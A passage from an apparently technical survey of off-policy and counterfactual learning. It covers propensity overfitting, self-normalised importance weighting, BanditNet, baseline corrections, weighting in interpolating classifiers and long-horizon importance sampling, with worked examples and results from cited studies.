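Adding 2 to every loss gives a right answer a loss of 0 and a wrong one a loss of 1. Copying the log now leads to a high estimated risk, but a policy that picks some other action for every logged input has a weight of zero on every record. Its estimated risk is therefore 0, the lowest possible value and the same as that of the best policy. With ten different inputs, 99% of all deterministic policies avoid the log in this way, so the estimate can't be used to distinguish the best policy from one picked at random.

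Swaminathan and Joachims named this problem propensity overfitting. It occurs in addition to ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in the losses.

### The mean importance weight

A simple check can reveal propensity overfitting. Let S(h) be the mean of the weights wᵢ over the log. For a policy fixed in advance, S(h) is 1 on average, because the propensities cancel:

Σ p(y|x) · h(y|x)/p(y|x) = Σ h(y|x) = 1,

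where the sums run over all actions y. This requires overlap. In the example above, the copying policy has a mean weight of k and the avoiding policy has a mean weight of 0.

Adding a constant C to every loss can also change which policy has the lowest estimated risk, because it changes R̂(h) by C·S(h), where S(h) is the mean weight. If S(h) were exactly 1 for every policy, all the estimates would change by the same amount. In a real log, S(h) varies between policies, so a large positive C favours policies with small weights, and a large negative C does the opposite.

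On average, the mean weight of a policy that copies every logged action equals the number of available actions. That number is 2 for a site with two headlines, but it can be far larger when an action has several parts. In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) released data on 103 million banner ads from the advertising company Criteo. The mean weight of a copying policy, which is the average of 1/p, was 12 for banners with one product and 3.5 billion for banners with six.

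Whether a policy's mean weight is suspiciously far from 1 depends on the size of the log and the smallest propensity. If the log has 10,000 records and no propensity is below 0.2, Hoeffding's inequality implies that a fixed policy's mean weight will differ from 1 by 0.1 or more with a probability below 0.001. If a trained policy's mean weight differs from 1 by that much, its weights probably account for part of its low estimated risk.

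But the check can give false alarms. Lefortier and colleagues applied it to a policy that chose products uniformly at random and had not been trained on the log. Its mean weight was 0.98 for one-product banners and 0.93 for two-product banners, and both 99% confidence intervals excluded 1. This is probably because some very rare banners have huge weights, and a log that misses them has a mean weight below 1. The intervals rely on normally distributed errors, which is a poor assumption for such skewed weights.

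An estimate can also be too high when the mean weight is 1. In the headline example, suppose a policy repeats the logged headline for the three visitors who clicked (two on A and one on B) and two A visitors who didn't, and switches the headline for everyone else. Its weights are 1.25 for those four A visitors, 5 for the B visitor and 0 for the rest, so their mean is 1. Its estimated value is 0.75, although no policy has a true value above 0.5.

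### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Swaminathan and Joachims use the mean weight to correct the estimate as well as to check it. The self-normalised estimator is

R̂_SN(h) = Σ δᵢ·wᵢ / Σ wᵢ = R̂(h)/S(h).

The formula itself is much older. If a log happens to contain too many heavily weighted records, the numerator and the denominator are both too large, so their errors partly cancel.

Adding a constant to every loss now has the same effect on every policy:

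Σ (δᵢ + C)·wᵢ / Σ wᵢ = R̂_SN(h) + C.

The estimate also stays between the lowest and highest losses in the log, because it is a weighted average of them: the fractions wᵢ/Σw are never negative and add up to 1. In the headline example, a log with three clicks on B gave an impossible click rate of 1.25. Its weights add up to 13.75, so the self-normalised estimate is 12.5/13.75, or 0.91. The estimated risk of the policy that copied ten random actions goes from −1,000 to −1 (if there were no hits), which is about right.

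Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the estimator biased, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. With a single visitor in the log, the weight cancels and the estimate is that visitor's outcome, whichever policy the editors want to evaluate. Over many such logs, the estimate would average 0.30, the click rate of the logging policy, instead of 0.45. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of visitors, and is only about 0.0015 with a hundred visitors.

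The estimator is still consistent. As the log grows, R̂(h) approaches the true risk and S(h) approaches 1, so their ratio approaches the true risk too. Like unbiasedness, consistency holds for each policy separately and does not by itself ensure an accurate estimate for a policy selected by a search.

Self-normalising often reduces the variance as well. With 1,000 visitors, it lowers the standard deviation for the policy that favours B from 0.0375 to about 0.029. But in experiments, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) found that self-normalising reduced the error in some settings with very large weights, made little difference in others and slightly increased the error in a few.

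### Norm-POEM

Swaminathan and Joachims had earlier published POEM, an algorithm that caps the weights and minimises the inverse propensity estimate plus a penalty on its estimated variance. *Norm-POEM* uses the self-normalised estimate instead. Both train fairly simple policies, whose scores are linear in the features.

The comparison used four datasets in which each example can have several labels. For each dataset, Swaminathan and Joachims trained a logging policy on 5% of the data, ran it over the training examples four times and recorded the labels it sampled. The learners received only the number of sampled labels that were wrong, not the correct labels. To test for propensity overfitting, they shifted the losses to be all negative or all positive. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test example over ten runs, with the mean weight in brackets.

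| Dataset | Labels | Logging policy | POEM, negative losses | POEM, positive losses | Norm-POEM, negative losses | Norm-POEM, positive losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 6 | 1.511 | 1.200 (1.782) | 2.059 (0.274) | 1.045 (0.981) | 1.058 (0.981) |
| Yeast | 14 | 5.577 | 4.520 (5.352) | 5.441 (0.028) | 3.876 (0.821) | 3.881 (0.840) |
| TMC | 22 | 3.442 | 2.152 (2.802) | 17.305 (0.000) | 2.072 (0.938) | 2.079 (0.941) |
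| LYRL | 4 | 1.459 | 0.914 (1.230) | 2.399 (0.175) | 0.799 (0.945) | 0.799 (0.945) |

POEM's mean weight was above 1 on every dataset when the losses were negative and below 1 when they were positive, as the theory predicts. On TMC with positive losses, the learned policy gave almost no probability to anything in the log. It got 17.3 of the 22 labels wrong on average, compared with 11 for random guessing. The logging policy had got most labels right, so avoiding its choices mostly meant choosing wrong labels. Norm-POEM's results hardly depended on whether the losses were shifted to be positive or negative.

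The failure on TMC overstates the practical gain, though. A NIPS reviewer of *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* pointed out that POEM was meant for losses between −1 and 0. With losses in that range, it got 2.152 labels wrong on TMC, only slightly more than Norm-POEM's 2.072. According to the reply to the reviewers, Norm-POEM won all ten runs on Yeast, but the figures listed there show that it lost the fifth, with 4.359 labels wrong to POEM's 4.206. It beat POEM by more than a full label in five of the runs, which account for about 95% of its average advantage on that dataset.

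Norm-POEM still needed the variance penalty. Without it, the loss on TMC rose to 3.609, worse than the logging policy's. However, Norm-POEM was faster than POEM, taking 228 seconds on TMC compared with 717. Swaminathan and Joachims observed that POEM kept increasing its parameters, pushing the probability of every training record with a negative loss toward 1.

### BanditNet

Training on small batches works for the plain estimate because its gradient is an average of one term per record, so a random batch gives the right gradient on average. The gradient of the self-normalised estimate can't be written this way, because replacing one record changes the denominator, which scales the contribution of every other record.

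Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018), in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, get around this with a method called *BanditNet*. Suppose the policy with the lowest self-normalised estimate has a mean weight of S*. Among policies with that same mean weight, the denominator is constant, so the best one simply has the lowest numerator. Minimising the numerator subject to S(h) = S* is a constrained problem, and the standard way to solve it is to introduce a multiplier λ and minimise

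(1/n) · Σ (δᵢ − λ)·wᵢ.

This is the plain estimate with λ subtracted from every loss, so a network can be trained on it in small batches. Because S* and the matching λ are unknown in advance, BanditNet trains a separate network for each of several values of λ and keeps the network with the lowest self-normalised estimate. A larger λ makes the adjusted losses more negative, which raises the mean weight of the trained policy.

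Joachims and colleagues tested BanditNet on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. A logging policy with a 49% error rate guessed the class of each training image, and the log recorded whether the guess was right. A 20-layer network trained on this log had a test error between 13% and 8.2%, depending on the number of records. With enough records, it matched the same network trained conventionally on 50,000 fully labelled images. With λ = 0, which is plain inverse propensity scoring, the trained network did worse than the logging policy.

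Values of λ between 0.8 and 1.0 worked well. At 0.9, a right guess has an adjusted loss of −0.9 and a wrong guess has one of 0.1, so the model mostly learns to imitate the right guesses. This suits the task unusually well, because a right guess reveals the full label and about half of the guesses were right. Click logs rarely show so directly which action was best.

In reinforcement learning, a common baseline is the expected loss of the current policy, which here was about 0.1. That was far too low for BanditNet, and the algebra suggests why. If λ equals the lowest self-normalised estimate of any policy, the adjusted objective cannot go below zero. The policy with that estimate reaches zero, but so does any policy that gives every logged action zero probability, since all its weights are zero. With a higher λ, policies that choose the logged actions with low losses get a lower objective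 than policies that avoid the logged actions.

### Choosing the baseline directly

BanditNet has to train many networks to find a good λ. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, start from a more general estimator. In terms of rewards r, it is

β + (1/n) · Σ wᵢ·(rᵢ − β),

which is unbiased for any baseline β fixed in advance. Its gradient is the same as BanditNet's when β and λ match (with the sign reversed for rewards). Gupta and colleagues derive a formula for the baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient, so a learner can calculate it from each batch instead of searching for it. In a simulated recommendation task with a linear policy, this gave better policies than BanditNet.

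They derive another baseline for evaluating a fixed policy and test it on logs from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN. The average relative error was 12.8% for plain inverse propensity scoring, 11.1% for the self-normalised estimator and 10.8% with the new baseline. The standard deviation was almost four percentage points, so the difference between the last two is too small to show which is more accurate.

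*Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) proves that in large logs the self-normalised estimator behaves like an estimator with a baseline fixed at the policy's true value. The best baseline is Cov(w, wr)/Var(w), which usually differs from the true value and gives an equal or lower error. For the policy that favours B, the true value is 0.45 and the best baseline is about 0.52, but with 1,000 visitors using the best baseline lowers the standard deviation only from 0.0286 to 0.0284. The reduction can be larger when the two policies differ more. Estimating the best baseline from the same log brings back a bias proportional to 1/n, but calculating it on a separate part of the log avoids this.

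When a fixed baseline is used for training, the estimate can again fall outside the range of the losses, a drawback that these results don't measure. In the example with 1,000 actions, if the log has one hit in ten records and the baseline is −1.5, a policy that copies the hit and avoids the other nine records has an estimated risk of −1.5 + 1,000 × (−0.5)/10 = −51.5.

### Where self-normalisation still fails

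If every logged loss is the same, the self-normalised estimate equals that loss for every policy with at least one positive weight. This removes the false reward for copying the log, but the log still lacks the information needed to choose among these policies. In the example with 1,000 actions, every loss is −1 in 99% of the ten-record logs. The estimate is undefined (0/0) for any policy that avoids all ten records in such a log, including the best policy.

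Another failure occurs without overlap. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) notes that the denominator is sure to average 1 only when overlap holds. Suppose an action is a number, which the logging policy draws uniformly between 0 and 1. The reward equals the action inside this range and is 0 outside it. The new policy draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the curve is centred on 0.9, the policy's true value is 0.73 and its self-normalised estimate settles at 0.87. If the centre moves to 1.2, outside the range, the true value drops to 0.02 but the estimate rises to 0.96. The few logged actions that still have much weight are all close to 1, and dividing by their small total weight hides how rarely the new policy would choose them. The mean weight would reveal the problem, because it is only 0.02 instead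 of about 1.

Even with overlap, a flexible policy can exploit the division by the sum of the weights. *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) proves that the self-normalised estimate reaches its maximum whenever a policy gives some probability to at least one record with the highest reward and none to any record with a lower reward. In the headline example, a policy could repeat the logged headline for the three visitors who clicked and switch it for the other seven. Only the clicks would then have any weight, and those weights add up to 7.5, so the self-normalised estimate is 1. The plain estimate for the same policy is 0.75, so self-normalising makes the overestimate worse here. In tasks with several steps, a policy can drop whole starting states from the average in the same way.

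Lawrence and colleagues add that when a policy avoids a logged output, the learner has no control over where the probability goes, and it may go to worse outputs. Stopping training early can prevent this, and a reward model that also scores unlogged outputs helps direct the freed probability to better ones. They report experiments from *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017), which adapted a German-to-English translation system to TED talks. The original system scored 22.76 on the test set in BLEU, which measures the overlap between a translation and a human reference. Training on sampled translations with the self-normalised objective added 0.58 points, and including a reward model raised the gain to 2.04.

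## When a model can fit every training example

A flexible model can fail in two other ways even when the importance weights are known and small. In classification, the weights may gradually stop affecting the model as it trains. In learning from logged decisions, the policy with the highest estimated value may repeat whatever actions the logging policy happened to take.

### Why the weights stop mattering

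Suppose a photo classifier is trained on ten times as many cats as dogs but will be used on equal numbers of each. If each dog counts ten times as much as each cat, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss in use, up to a constant factor. A simple model has to get some examples wrong, and the weights determine which errors add most to the loss. But a flexible model can classify every training example correctly and with high confidence. All the losses are then close to zero, even after the dogs' losses are multiplied by ten. Many models achieve this and have nearly the same weighted loss, so the result depends on which one the training algorithm reaches.

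For two classes, cross-entropy loss is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)), where the *margin* z is the model's score for a positive example or the negated score for a negative example. For large margins, the loss is close to e^(−z). It never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the margins even after the model classifies every training example correctly.

Consider a positive example at x = 1 with a weight of 10 and a negative example at x = −1 with a weight of 1. The score is a·x + b, so the boundary between the classes is at −b/a. If the loss is e^(−z), and gradient descent starts from a = b = 0 and takes very small steps, the margins at time t (the step size times the number of steps) are

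ln(1 + 20t) for the positive example and ln(1 + 2t) for the negative one.

The boundary starts near −0.82, which gives the heavily weighted class most of the space between the points. It moves to −0.47 at t = 1, −0.18 at t = 100 and −0.07 at t = 1,000,000, and converges to the midpoint, where equal weights would have put it. The weight of 10 never adds more than ln 10, or about 2.3, to the positive example's margin, so its effect on the boundary shrinks as both margins grow.

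The same thing happens with any *linearly separable* data, which a flat boundary can split into the two classes without error. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on such a loss approaches the *maximum-margin* classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains why weights cannot change this boundary. Giving a point a weight of 10 is the same as putting ten copies of it in the data, and the copies are all at the same distance from the boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves the result for weighted losses and extends it, under similar assumptions, to nonlinear networks.

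### How the effect fades in practice

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of each. They weighted the classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256, trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), and repeated each run from nine random starting points.

Early in training, networks that gave dogs more weight labelled more of the test images as dogs. The differences shrank as training continued, and by the end the weights had no clear relation to the share of images labelled as dogs. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted networks agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of the networks that differed only in their starting point. This comparison somewhat overstates how similar the differently weighted networks were, because their labels were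 majority votes over nine runs, which are less noisy than single runs.

The fading effect of the weights isn't always a fault. A clear photograph of a cat should be labelled "cat" however heavily dogs are weighted, so with clean labels the weights should not change the best answer. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, the weights still made little difference, because the network could fit the wrong labels too. In another test, they removed part of one class and weighted the other down to compensate, but the trained networks still favoured the larger class.

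They found the same fading when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. But its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, and people usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four, so many models in practical use probably keep some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment over 500 epochs, and the effect vanished there too.

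L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the effect. The two-point example suggests why. If a penalty held a at 2, the best boundary would be at −0.58, but if it held a at 20, the boundary would be at −0.06. The size of the correction then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with how the training data differ from the target population. Byrd and Lipton point out that this leaves practitioners with no principled way to choose the penalty.

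Dropout does not penalise large parameters, and it did not restore the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, seemed to help. The weights still affected a residual network that used it after 1,000 epochs, but the same network without it behaved like the others. Byrd and Lipton could not explain this, since the final layer still had large parameters.

Stopping training early is another way to keep the effect of loss weights. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without loss weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but not the rare ones until step 183. With loss weights, it had improved on both by step 70.

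They explain this with a simplified model that has a squared loss and enough parameters to fit every label. In that model, the network takes longer to learn distinctions that involve fewer examples. If common classes are R times as large as rare ones, the last distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the first, or about 3.2 times as long when R is 10. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size reduce this ratio to 1.13 when R is 10, and keep it below 1.42 for any R. The network eventually fits the labels exactly with or without the weights, so the weights change the order of learning but not its end point. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also note that convergence to the maximum-margin classifier is exponentially slow even for linear models, as in the two-point example, so we can infer little from the theoretical end point about a network that trains for an ordinary length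 of time.

### Changing the loss or the weights

Wang and colleagues argue that the exponential tail of the loss is at fault rather than the flexibility of the model. They propose losses with a *polynomial* tail, such as 1/z for large margins. In general, the loss is 1/(z − (β − 1))^α once z reaches a threshold β, and below the threshold it can be any function that keeps the whole loss smooth, convex and decreasing. On separable data, gradient descent with a linear classifier then approaches the direction that minimises

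Σ wᵢ/zᵢ^α,

where the zᵢ are the margins for a parameter vector of length 1. This direction depends on the weights however long training lasts.

With the loss 1/z in the two-point example, the cube of each margin grows in proportion to the example's weight. The ratio of the margins therefore approaches the cube root of 10, about 2.15, and the boundary settles at −0.37 instead of returning to the midpoint. Making one margin ten times the other would require a weight of 1,000.

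Wang and colleagues find the same cube in a more realistic setting, with two clusters of points in very many dimensions and far more training examples from one cluster than from the other. The unbiased weight for the rare class would be the imbalance ratio, but if the weight is close to the *cube* of that ratio, the classifier's test error has an upper bound that goes to zero in suitable conditions. Cross-entropy leads to the maximum-margin classifier whatever the weights. If the imbalance is severe enough, that classifier has an error of at least 1/8 because it almost ignores the rare class.

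They tested neural networks on telling cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with ten times as many cats in the training data, and on recognising blonde hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which some combinations of hair colour and gender are rare. The table gives accuracy on balanced test sets, averaged over ten runs. The stronger weights are the unbiased ones raised to the power 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for CelebA.

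| Training | Weights | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, polynomial | CelebA, cross-entropy | CelebA, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past 100% training accuracy | None | 60.5% | 56.4% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Past 100% training accuracy | Unbiased | 57.8% | 60.4% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Past 100% training accuracy | Stronger | 57.4% | 63.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| Stopped early | Unbiased | 62.5% | 63.4% | 84.9% | 84.0% |
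| Stopped early | Stronger | 61.2% | 63.5% | 85.1% | 85.9% |

In the fully trained networks, weights helped with the polynomial loss and stronger weights helped more, but neither helped with cross-entropy. The practical gain is smaller than this suggests. On CIFAR-10, the polynomial loss with unbiased weights did no better than unweighted cross-entropy. Cross-entropy with unbiased weights and early stopping came within half a point of the best fully trained network on CIFAR-10 and beat the best one on CelebA by two points. Discarding examples from the larger CelebA groups also worked well, giving 82.3% accuracy overall and 72.1% on the worst group, compared with 82.4% and 53.3% for a tuned version of the polynomial loss.

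Stronger weights can also help a model that is too small to fit every example. A common way to adapt a large network is to retrain only its last layer on fresh data, and those data are often not separable. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study this case for two bell-shaped classes and a squared loss. Let π be the rare class's share of the data and κ the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. The weight on the rare class that gives both classes the same error is

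(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1)·κ/(2π − κ).

The first term is the classical unbiased weight, and the second is a correction that shrinks to zero as the data grow. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per dimension, the unbiased weight is 4 but the best weight is 7. If κ is 2π or more (here, 2.5 examples per dimension or fewer), no finite weight gives the two classes equal errors. In tests on photographs, the larger weight clearly reduced the error on the worse class when there were only 20 examples for retraining. The formula was less accurate on real data than on simulated data, partly because it requires an estimate of how many dimensions the network actually uses.

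### Repeating the logged action

A flexible policy can fail more seriously when it learns from logged decisions. Suppose a site has two headlines, A and B, and measures reward in minutes of reading. One reader would read for one minute if shown A and two if shown B. The logging policy showed each headline with probability ½, so no importance weight can exceed 2. The new policy shows this reader A with probability h(A) and B with probability h(B).

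If the log contains A, the reader contributes 1 × h(A)/0.5 = 2·h(A) to the estimated value, which is highest when the policy always shows A. If it contains B, the reader contributes 2 × h(B)/0.5 = 4·h(B), which is highest when the policy always shows B. The average over both cases is h(A) + 2·h(B), the policy's true value, so the estimate is unbiased. This average is highest when the policy always shows B. But the log contains only one headline for each reader, so a policy that can treat each reader separately will repeat whichever headline the reader happened to see.

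*Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) calls an objective *action-stable* at a data point if the same prediction is optimal whichever action the logging policy took. The inverse propensity objective is action-stable only if exactly one action has a positive reward after subtracting any baseline. Otherwise the policy copies or avoids the logged action, as in Swaminathan and Joachims's examples of propensity overfitting.

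For a policy that can fit every record, only the sign of the adjusted reward matters. The size of the weight makes no difference, so capping the weights or otherwise reducing their variance does not help.

*Regret* is the difference in value between the best policy and the learned one. For two actions, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a policy that fits the objective at every logged context has an expected regret on those contexts of at least

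τ · E[p_u(x)·Δ(x)],

where τ is the smallest propensity, p_u(x) is the probability that the objective is unstable at context x, and Δ(x) is the difference between the two actions' expected rewards. The bound does not depend on the number of records. In the headline example it is ½ × 1 × 1 = ½ a minute per reader, and the policy loses exactly that much because it shows A to half the readers.

If the logging policy had shown B 90% of the time, the loss would have been only 0.1. In both cases the learned policy does no better on the logged readers than the logging policy did. A more random logging policy normally provides better evidence about every action, but here it increases the regret. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare this randomness to label noise. For any two-class problem, they construct logged decisions with noiseless rewards for which maximising the weighted objective is the same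 as fitting labels that have each been flipped with a fixed probability.

The problem depends on how often contexts repeat. If the log contains ten identical readers, the policy has to treat them alike, and it wrongly chooses A only if at most three of them saw B, which happens in about 17% of logs. With a hundred identical readers, it almost never makes the wrong choice. But when contexts are long browsing histories or photographs, nearly every one is unique.

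Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the simplest flexible policy can perform badly on new contexts as well as logged ones. This nearest-neighbour policy finds the most similar logged context and takes the action that best fits the objective there. In their example, one action always has a reward of 1 and the other 1 + Δ, and the logging policy picks between them at random. The nearest-neighbour policy has a regret of Δ/2 even with unlimited data, but no regret if the log contains the rewards of both actions. They conjecture that a similar result holds for neural networks.

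### Why regression on rewards escapes

An alternative is to train a model f(x, a) to predict the reward of action a in context x by minimising the squared error on the logged actions. The policy then chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. This objective is action-stable because, if a reader would spend one minute on A and two on B, predicting those times gives zero error whichever action was logged. If the log only shows the reader's time on A, the model has to predict their time on B from similar readers who saw B. A flexible model can fit every logged reward exactly and still predict the unlogged rewards well.

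Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the regret of this method is at most (2/√τ) times the root mean squared error of the predictions, averaged over contexts and logged actions. Any guarantee that a flexible regression model predicts well on new data therefore also limits the regret. (Doubly robust estimation, which combines a reward model with importance weights, gives the same policy as plain regression when flexible models fit both parts to the same data.)

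To separate this problem from ordinary overfitting, they define *bandit error* as the value lost because the log contains only the chosen action's reward. It is the value of a policy that learns from the rewards of all actions, minus the value of one that learns from the log. It can be negative, because if the logging policy was nearly optimal and the rewards are very noisy, copying its actions may work better than trusting the rewards.

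One simulation used 100 contexts with ten features, two actions, rewards linear in the features, and a network with 512 hidden units. It kept the contexts and rewards fixed and redrew the logged actions 20 times. The policies trained with the weighted objective differed greatly between draws, while those trained with regression hardly changed. Over 50 new datasets, the weighted objective had a large bandit error and regression had almost none.

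The second experiment used CIFAR-10, with a reward of 1 for the right class and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting a baseline of 0.1 gives adjusted rewards of 0.9 and −0.1, so only the right class has a positive reward and the objective is stable. With a baseline of −0.1, the adjusted rewards are 1.1 and 0.1, which are both positive, so the objective is unstable, although the best policy is the same. The unstable version had by far the largest bandit error. Regression had the smallest, both with a uniformly random logging policy and with the one Joachims and colleagues had used to test BanditNet. The stable version did about as well as regression on the BanditNet log.

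A baseline of 0.1 is equivalent to the λ of 0.9 that worked well for BanditNet. Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that classification tests make such methods look more reliable than they are. In these tests, one action earns 1 and the rest earn 0, so any baseline between 0 and 1 makes the objective stable. Most real rewards don't have this structure. If one reader would spend one minute on A and two on B, and another would spend three and four, no single baseline lies between the two rewards for both readers. The baseline would have to vary with the context, and finding the right one is in general as hard as predicting the rewards.

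They assume that the logging policy gave every action a reasonable probability and that the propensities are known. They caution that the weighted objective may do better than regression if some actions were never tried, if unrecorded factors influenced both the actions and the rewards, if the actions are continuous, or if the model is too small to represent the true rewards. Early stopping might also somewhat improve the policy trained with the unstable objective, because the policy's true value rose and then fell during training.

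### When sampling bias offsets overfitting

Removing a bias can also make a flexible model slightly worse. In *active learning*, a program picks examples from an unlabelled pool for people to label, usually the ones that are hardest for the current model. The labelled examples are harder than typical ones, so their average loss overestimates the risk. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) looked at 15 much-cited papers on active learning with neural networks. Only two of them mentioned this bias, and neither corrected it.

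Their own correction gives a weight to each labelled example. If the pool has N examples, M of them get labels, and the program chose the m-th one with probability q, its weight is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)·q) − 1).

A uniformly random choice gives every example a weight of 1. If the program labels 100 examples from a pool of 1,000, and it was twice as likely to choose the first example as a uniform choice would have been, that example's weight is 0.55. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the risk for a fixed model, and its variance can be lower than that of the plain average if the program tends to choose examples with high losses.

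For linear regression, training on the corrected estimate reduced the test loss. Farquhar and colleagues then trained a Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty about its parameters, on a version of MNIST with unequal classes and some wrong labels. The correction removed the estimate's bias and reduced its variance, but networks trained on the corrected estimate had a slightly higher test loss and lower accuracy than those trained on the plain average. In variations with other data and another kind of network, the correction made little difference or made results slightly worse.

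Their explanation is that active learning makes the estimated risk too high, while overfitting makes it too low. Linear regression showed little overfitting, so removing the sampling bias made the objective more accurate. For the neural network on MNIST, the two biases were about the same size and partly cancelled. On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), overfitting was the larger bias.

This explanation fits their measurements but is incomplete. Adding the same amount to every model's estimated risk would not change which model has the lowest, so the sampling bias can help only if it penalises overfitted models more than others. Farquhar and colleagues describe the bias as an improvised form of regularisation. They recommend the correction for training when they expect little overfitting, and for measuring the risk of a finished model with labels that were not used to choose its parameters.

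## Long sequences and policies that avoid bad starting points

Many policies make a series of decisions. For example, a doctor adjusts a patient's drugs every few hours, and a tutoring program chooses one exercise after another. Each record in the log is then an *episode*, which consists of a starting state, the actions that followed, and the later states and rewards. Importance weighting still gives an unbiased estimate for a fixed policy, but each episode's weight is now a product with one factor per step, which makes the estimates much noisier. A flexible policy can also remove bad episodes from the average more easily, because a single factor of zero makes the whole weight zero.

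### How the weights multiply

The probability of an episode depends on the starting state, the policy's choices and the way the environment responds. Only the choices differ between the new policy and the logging policy, so the other parts cancel in the ratio. For H steps, the weight is

w = (h(a₁|s₁)/p₁) × (h(a₂|s₂)/p₂) × … × (h(a_H|s_H)/p_H),

where s is the state, a the action and p the propensity at each step.

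Each factor averages 1 whatever happened before, so the product also averages 1. But the second moments multiply. Suppose the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy chooses them 55% and 45% of the time. Each factor is then 1.1 or 0.9, and its second moment is (1.21 + 0.81)/2 = 1.01. This is harmless for a single decision, but over 1,000 decisions the second moment is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, so roughly 21,000 logged episodes provide as much information as one episode from the new policy. In the headline example, where the second moment was 3.25 for one decision, it would be about 131,000 for ten.

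Meanwhile, the typical weight shrinks. In the 1,000-step example, the median weight is about 0.007, and rare episodes with very large weights keep the average at 1. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) proved in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that, under fairly general conditions, the weight goes to zero exponentially fast as episodes get longer, while the variance of the estimate grows exponentially.

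When a log lacks the rare episodes, the measured variance also understates how noisy the estimate is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation of 100,000 episodes in which the measured variance was lower at 64 steps than at 32, although the true variance can only grow with the number of steps. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports extreme weights in medical records. Its evaluation of a learned treatment policy on 44,894 stroke patients had an effective sample size of 93.6 and a largest weight of 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

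The number of steps is partly the analyst's choice. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses up to 80 hours of data per patient. For the same patients, the usual four-hour steps give at most 20 factors, while one-hour steps give up to 80 and a higher variance. Making each decision last longer has the opposite effect. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) considers policies that choose among fixed routines lasting at least J steps. If the old and new policies use the same routines, the worst-case variance grows as 2^(H/J) instead of 2^H.

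### Weighting each reward by the decisions before it

A decision cannot affect rewards that came earlier. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, used this fact to shorten the products. Their *per-decision* estimator multiplies the reward at step t by the factors up to step t only:

(1/n) · Σ over episodes of Σ over t of r_t · w₁ · w₂ · … · w_t.

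This estimator is still unbiased without the later factors, because they average 1 given everything up to step t. In the example with 1,000 decisions, the weight on the 100th reward has a second moment of 2.7 instead of 21,000. But the weight on the last reward still includes every factor, so its second moment stays the same, and in many medical problems the only reward is whether the patient survives, which comes last.

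Per-decision weighting can even increase the variance. Suppose every episode has a reward of +1 at the first step and −1 at the second. The total is always 0, so the estimate from weighting whole episodes is exactly 0. The per-decision estimate is the average of w₁ − w₁·w₂, which varies from log to log. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill give a two-step example in which the variance rises from 0.12 to 0.24. They also show that in long episodes the per-decision variance still grows exponentially unless later rewards shrink fast enough. Guo and colleagues prove that the self-normalised estimator can also need exponentially many episodes.

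Some of this difficulty comes from the method rather than the problem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes a task with two actions and only one state. The logging policy acts at random, and the new policy always takes the same action. With 20 steps, only about one logged episode in a million matches the new policy throughout, and all the others have zero weight. Yet the task is easy, because an analyst can ignore the sequences and average the rewards that followed each action. Value-based methods extend this idea to many states by estimating the future reward from each state and action. They rely on the *Markov* property, which requires the recorded state to contain everything about the past that affects the future.

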